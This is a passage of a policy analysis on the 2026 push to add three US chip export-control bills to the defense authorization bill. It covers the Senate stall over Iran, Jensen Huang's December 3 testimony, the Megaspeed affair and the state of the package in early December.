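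Six months could still make a large difference. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the administration delivered its strategy a month later, a 24-month freeze would last until the end of January 2029, after the next president had taken office. An 18-month freeze would end in July 2028, leaving the Trump administration almost six months to allow better chips.

Beijing objected within days of the news. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move to put the three measures in the defense bill as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. China was itself restricting imports of the H200, so it probably had more to lose from the MATCH Act than from a US ban on such chips.

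### A defense bill stalled over Iran

The larger danger to the chip bills that summer was a dispute over the war in Iran and the defense bill's cost. Senate Democrats opposed both, and on July 14 they voted against starting debate on the bill. The manager's amendment could not pass while the Senate was unable to take up the bill.

The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212, with almost all Democrats opposed. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that by supporting anything on defense "we are de facto supporting this war". The House had also agreed to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter ID requirements, before sending the defense bill to the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, and Senate Republican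 leaders said they didn't have the votes for it.

When Cooper and Burke compared the two defense bills in mid-October 2026, the Senate bill was still the committee version. By the same point in 2025, the full Senate had already passed GAIN, which put it in a stronger formal position. The chip bills' supporters in 2026 had an agreed package but no Senate vote behind it, so they depended on the leaders who would negotiate the final text.

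Chip exports were also a diplomatic issue. During Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in September, Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to press the president over China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia and AMD were lobbying that month too. A ban in law would prevent Trump from trading Blackwell sales for Chinese concessions without going back to Congress.

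Public opposition continued into November. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that lawmakers should leave the chip measures out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. A "clean" defense bill has no provisions on other subjects, a reasonable approach that Congress has rarely followed.

### Huang, Megaspeed and Commerce's November rule

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, was already under investigation over possible diversion. In November 2026, it emerged that Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang stepped down as chief executive, Colette Kress briefly replaced him, and he was back in the job by December 3.

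The relationship matters for export policy mainly if it affected how Nvidia treated a customer that might have been diverting chips. Nvidia said it had found substantially all of the chips it sold to Megaspeed. Until investigators settle the matter, the disclosure is a reason to examine Nvidia's compliance more closely, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

It also came four months after the chip bills were added to the Senate package, so it can't explain how they got in. It probably affected people who had not yet taken a position, and how hard Nvidia was willing to fight.

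That month the Commerce Department also issued its rule against renting large quantities of restricted chips to China. The Overwatch Act in the defense package would target the same practice, which neither the Chip Security Act nor GAIN addressed. Faisal reports that it includes language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese AI firms that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. With Commerce's rule already in place, a statute would mainly prevent a later administration from dropping the restriction on its own.

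### The December 3 hearing

On December 3, Huang answered the Senate Banking Committee's questions for more than three hours. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the main subjects as chip smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and the undisclosed relationship.

Tim Scott, the committee's chair, took a much harder line than the committee's Republicans had after meeting privately with Huang a year earlier. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said, and told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. He complained about smuggling, sales through third countries and Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

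Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China, and blamed the administration for allowing the sales. She also said she wanted to rein in AI development generally and would fight for that in the next Congress. Most Republicans on the committee are unlikely to join that effort, but Warren argued that people could agree to keep American AI technology from China's military whatever they thought about domestic regulation.

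Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China and said he supported tighter controls. Banks asked how he could support them now when Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN. Faisal reported that Huang did not recall the comment Banks was asking about.

Banks's figure is too high, but Nvidia did change its position. It now had much less revenue to lose by supporting the controls. It had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. China had provided about 2% of its data center revenue in the latest quarter, and the administration was not letting it sell Blackwells there anyway. Supporting the controls still meant giving up the chance of a large Chinese business later, which Nvidia had fought for in 2025, but it might satisfy angry senators and avoid something worse. Three days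 before the hearing, the company had announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

Huang's support is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia now thinks the bills are good policy, but it still mattered politically. In 2025, a Republican who opposed GAIN could cite the objections of America's most valuable chip company. That argument is hard to make after Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that controls should be tighter.

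At the end of the hearing, Thom Tillis moved to let Scott subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he failed to testify in public on December 17. The committee agreed by voice vote, and no senator objected aloud. Lutnick had pulled out of a public hearing planned for December 10 and then offered a private interview before agreeing to the December 17 hearing, according to Faisal (2026), in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, also reported the vote.

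Lutnick's testimony is directly relevant to the Chip Security Act because his department would write and enforce the act's main rule. If senators conclude that Commerce ignored warnings about smuggling, they will have more reason to put firm requirements in the law and leave less to the department's discretion. But negotiators may already have settled the text by December 17.

### Scott's agreement

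Shortly before opening the hearing, Scott agreed to let the three bills into the defense package. This was the last approval they needed. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called it "a significant endorsement".

The bills had reached this point with several advantages that GAIN lacked.

| | GAIN in 2025 | The three bills in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the House committee responsible for export controls | No | Yes, for versions of all three |
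| Passed by the full Senate before the final negotiations | Yes | No, as of mid-October |
| House leaders | Probably refused | Agreed |
| White House | Lobbied against it | No public position as of mid-July |
| Nvidia | Lobbied against it | Huang voiced support for tighter controls |

The most important change is that House leaders, whose refusal probably sank GAIN, have agreed to the 2026 package. If the White House wanted to stop it, it would have to get several leaders to back out of an agreement, which is harder than asking them not to make one.

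### Where the package stood on December 4, 2026

As of the latest reports, dated December 4, 2026, negotiators had not released the final defense bill. Bloomberg expected it as soon as that week, according to Faisal. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed documents for the House bill but no compromise text, and neither chamber had voted on a final agreement.

According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act in the package would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Allowing either one suggests that negotiators were working from a 2026 version rather than the original, which would have required every chip to be able to verify its location. Warren described the aim as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Inventory monitoring would not require tags, since an auditor can count chips without them.

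Several details will decide how strong the act is:

- whether companies must report chips they can't account for, or Commerce may leave that duty out of its rule, as Huizenga's June text allowed;
- whether Commerce can waive the requirements;
- how often companies must carry out audits, and whether the audits must be unannounced; and
- how long Commerce has to write the rule.

The final text will also determine whether any of GAIN survives. Faisal's summary of the Overwatch Act mentions the 18-month ban, the limits on remote access and the 30-day window for Congress to block other sales. It doesn't mention the certificate on American supply or the license exemption for trusted companies, though either could still be in the bill. When American Compass lobbied for the act earlier in the year, it described the supply condition as part of the act.

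The defense bill must then pass both chambers, and Democrats could again block it in the Senate. The chip bills give some Democrats a reason to support it, since Warren backs all three, but they do not address Democratic objections to the Iran war. The SAVE America Act was another obstacle in the summer, and a final bill that still included it would probably fail in the Senate.

Trump's position is the largest uncertainty. Neither Faisal nor Political Wire reported that he had endorsed or opposed the package. The ban on Blackwell sales matches his administration's own policy, and he would have to reject the whole defense bill to stop the other provisions if he disliked them. But he had threatened in the summer not to sign anything before the voting bill, and that threat matters more late in a Congress. A president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If Congress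 adjourns before the time is up, an unsigned bill dies, and members have no veto to override.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the defense bill is not law by then, or if negotiators drop the chip provisions at the last moment, the sponsors will have to introduce all three bills again.
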